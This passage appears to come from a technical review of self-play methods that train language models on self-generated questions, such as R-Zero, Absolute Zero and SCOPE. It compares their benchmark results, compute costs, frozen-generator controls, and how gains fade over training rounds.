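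Absolute Zero mainly compares its results with those of models that other groups trained. Its best 7-billion-parameter model averages 50.4% on coding and mathematics, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 human examples. However, the two started from different base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder for Absolute Zero and Qwen2.5-7B for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Comparisons from the same starting model are mixed. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored about 46.8%, between SimpleRL-Zoo at 46.3% (8,500 examples) and Open-Reasoner-Zero at 48.6%. Starting from the coding model, it beat the best listed human-data model by 6.1 points. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 19.2%, below SimpleRL's 20.5%. Since each group used its own recipe, these differences may have little to do with the prompts. But the results show that a model can score in the range of human-data models without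 any problems supplied by people, at least where a computer can check the answers.

### What the generator costs

In each round of R-Zero, the challenger generates 8,000 candidate questions and the solver answers each one ten times, which takes 80,000 rollouts. The trainer keeps only the questions with three to seven matching answers. The solver then trains for 15 updates with five rollouts per question. If a batch holds 128 questions, this training uses 9,600 rollouts, so screening uses more than eight times as many. Training the challenger takes additional compute.

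A trainer with a fixed set and known answers needs none of this and could spend the 80,000 rollouts on a much longer run or larger groups. SCOPE has similar overhead, because its judge must write criteria and grade several attempts before a task can enter the training set. A trained generator would therefore beat human data at equal compute only if its lead held up against a much longer fixed-data run, which is unlikely for a lead of a point or less.

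For someone who has no suitable prompts, a generator might be a cheaper way to get them, because curated prompts and reference answers cost money. None of these papers reports the cost of both options.

### Frozen generators and saved prompts

Part of a trained generator's benefit may come simply from supplying new questions. Huang and colleagues tested this by training solvers on questions from an untrained generator.

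| Starting model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

The untrained challenger provides about two-thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B and roughly 30% for the others. Training the challenger adds 1.5 to 1.8 points for three of the models and 4.9 for Qwen3-4B, where more than half of the extra gain comes from two of the seven benchmarks. The trained challenger scores higher than the untrained one on all four models, which makes a chance result less likely, though there is only one score per arm.

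The kind of task seems to matter about as much. Absolute Zero also trains its task creator, but to write programming puzzles instead of mathematics questions. When Huang and colleagues ran it on these models, it scored between 0.4 points below and 1.4 points above the untrained challenger on the same mathematics tests.

Later work supports the same conclusion to varying degrees. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to use software tools, freezing the creator lowered the overall score by 2.1 points. Freezing both the creator and the copy of the solver that rates its tasks lowered the score by 3.2 points. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that a frozen 7-billion-parameter creator still raised question-answering scores by an average of 11.9 points, although scores fell on some questions that need several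 searches. A weaker, 3-billion-parameter creator wrote poorer tasks, and training on them could harm the solver. For open-ended tasks, *SCOPE* found that a frozen challenger stopped producing improvements after the first round.

These controls don't fully isolate adaptation, because a trained challenger may have learned to write better questions for solvers at any level. R-Zero's first round suggests this. The challenger trains for five updates against the starting model, then stays fixed while the solver trains on its questions for 15 updates, so the first round amounts to a fixed set tailored to the starting model.

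For Qwen3-4B, most of the benefit came from that first round, which put the solver 3.7 points above the version with the untrained challenger, according to the *R-Zero* project page. The next two rounds added only 1.0 point. For Qwen3-8B, the lead after the first round was 1.5 points, and the next two rounds added 1.3. Even the later gains may not come from adapting to the solver's progress, since each round also supplies new questions and more updates.

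A replay control would settle this. The experimenter would save every question from all three rounds, shuffle them, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them for the same number of updates. If that copy did as well as the original solver, the questions would be enough without live adjustment. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system with a similar design, DARC, which trains its question writer towards set levels of difficulty and then builds the curriculum offline.

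Nobody seems to have run a replay control in preference training. The nearest result is from eva, which did about as well when the solver trained on old and evolved prompts together as when it trained in two rounds. Language Self-Play would be awkward to test even with a frozen challenger, because the challenger and solver share weights, so training the solver also changes the challenger. The experimenter would need a separate copy of the starting model to write the prompts.

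### Do the gains last?

| Method and starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | not run |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | not run |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | not run |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
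| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

SCOPE's models improved in every round, but by less in the third than in the second. Most of R-Zero's gains came in the first round, and all three of its models later declined. The 4-billion-parameter model matched the one trained on human data for a while, but by the fourth round it was 2.5 points behind.

Wrong answer labels may contribute to the decline, but label accuracy alone doesn't predict when it starts. As the questions got harder, the solver's majority answer, which served as the label, was right less often. GPT-4o agreed with 79% of the labels in the first round and 63% in the third. But by a separate check with Gemini, about 71% of the smallest model's labels were right when it began to decline, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only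 on a model's own output also reduces variety. Kuba and colleagues saw some early runs degenerate into nonsense, with the solver answering most requests in Python.

Sharing weights between the two roles may make performance decline sooner. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both, its score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 45.57 by the third, while separate models were still improving. Language Self-Play also shares weights. It says that its full version can train more or less indefinitely, but it reports only final win rates.

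A developer also has to know when to stop training. R-Zero's main results all come from the end of the third round, when the 4-billion-parameter model peaked on the paper's benchmarks. The two smaller models peaked earlier. Choosing the round without looking at the test scores requires a separate set of questions with trustworthy answers, so a method meant to work without human data would still need some.
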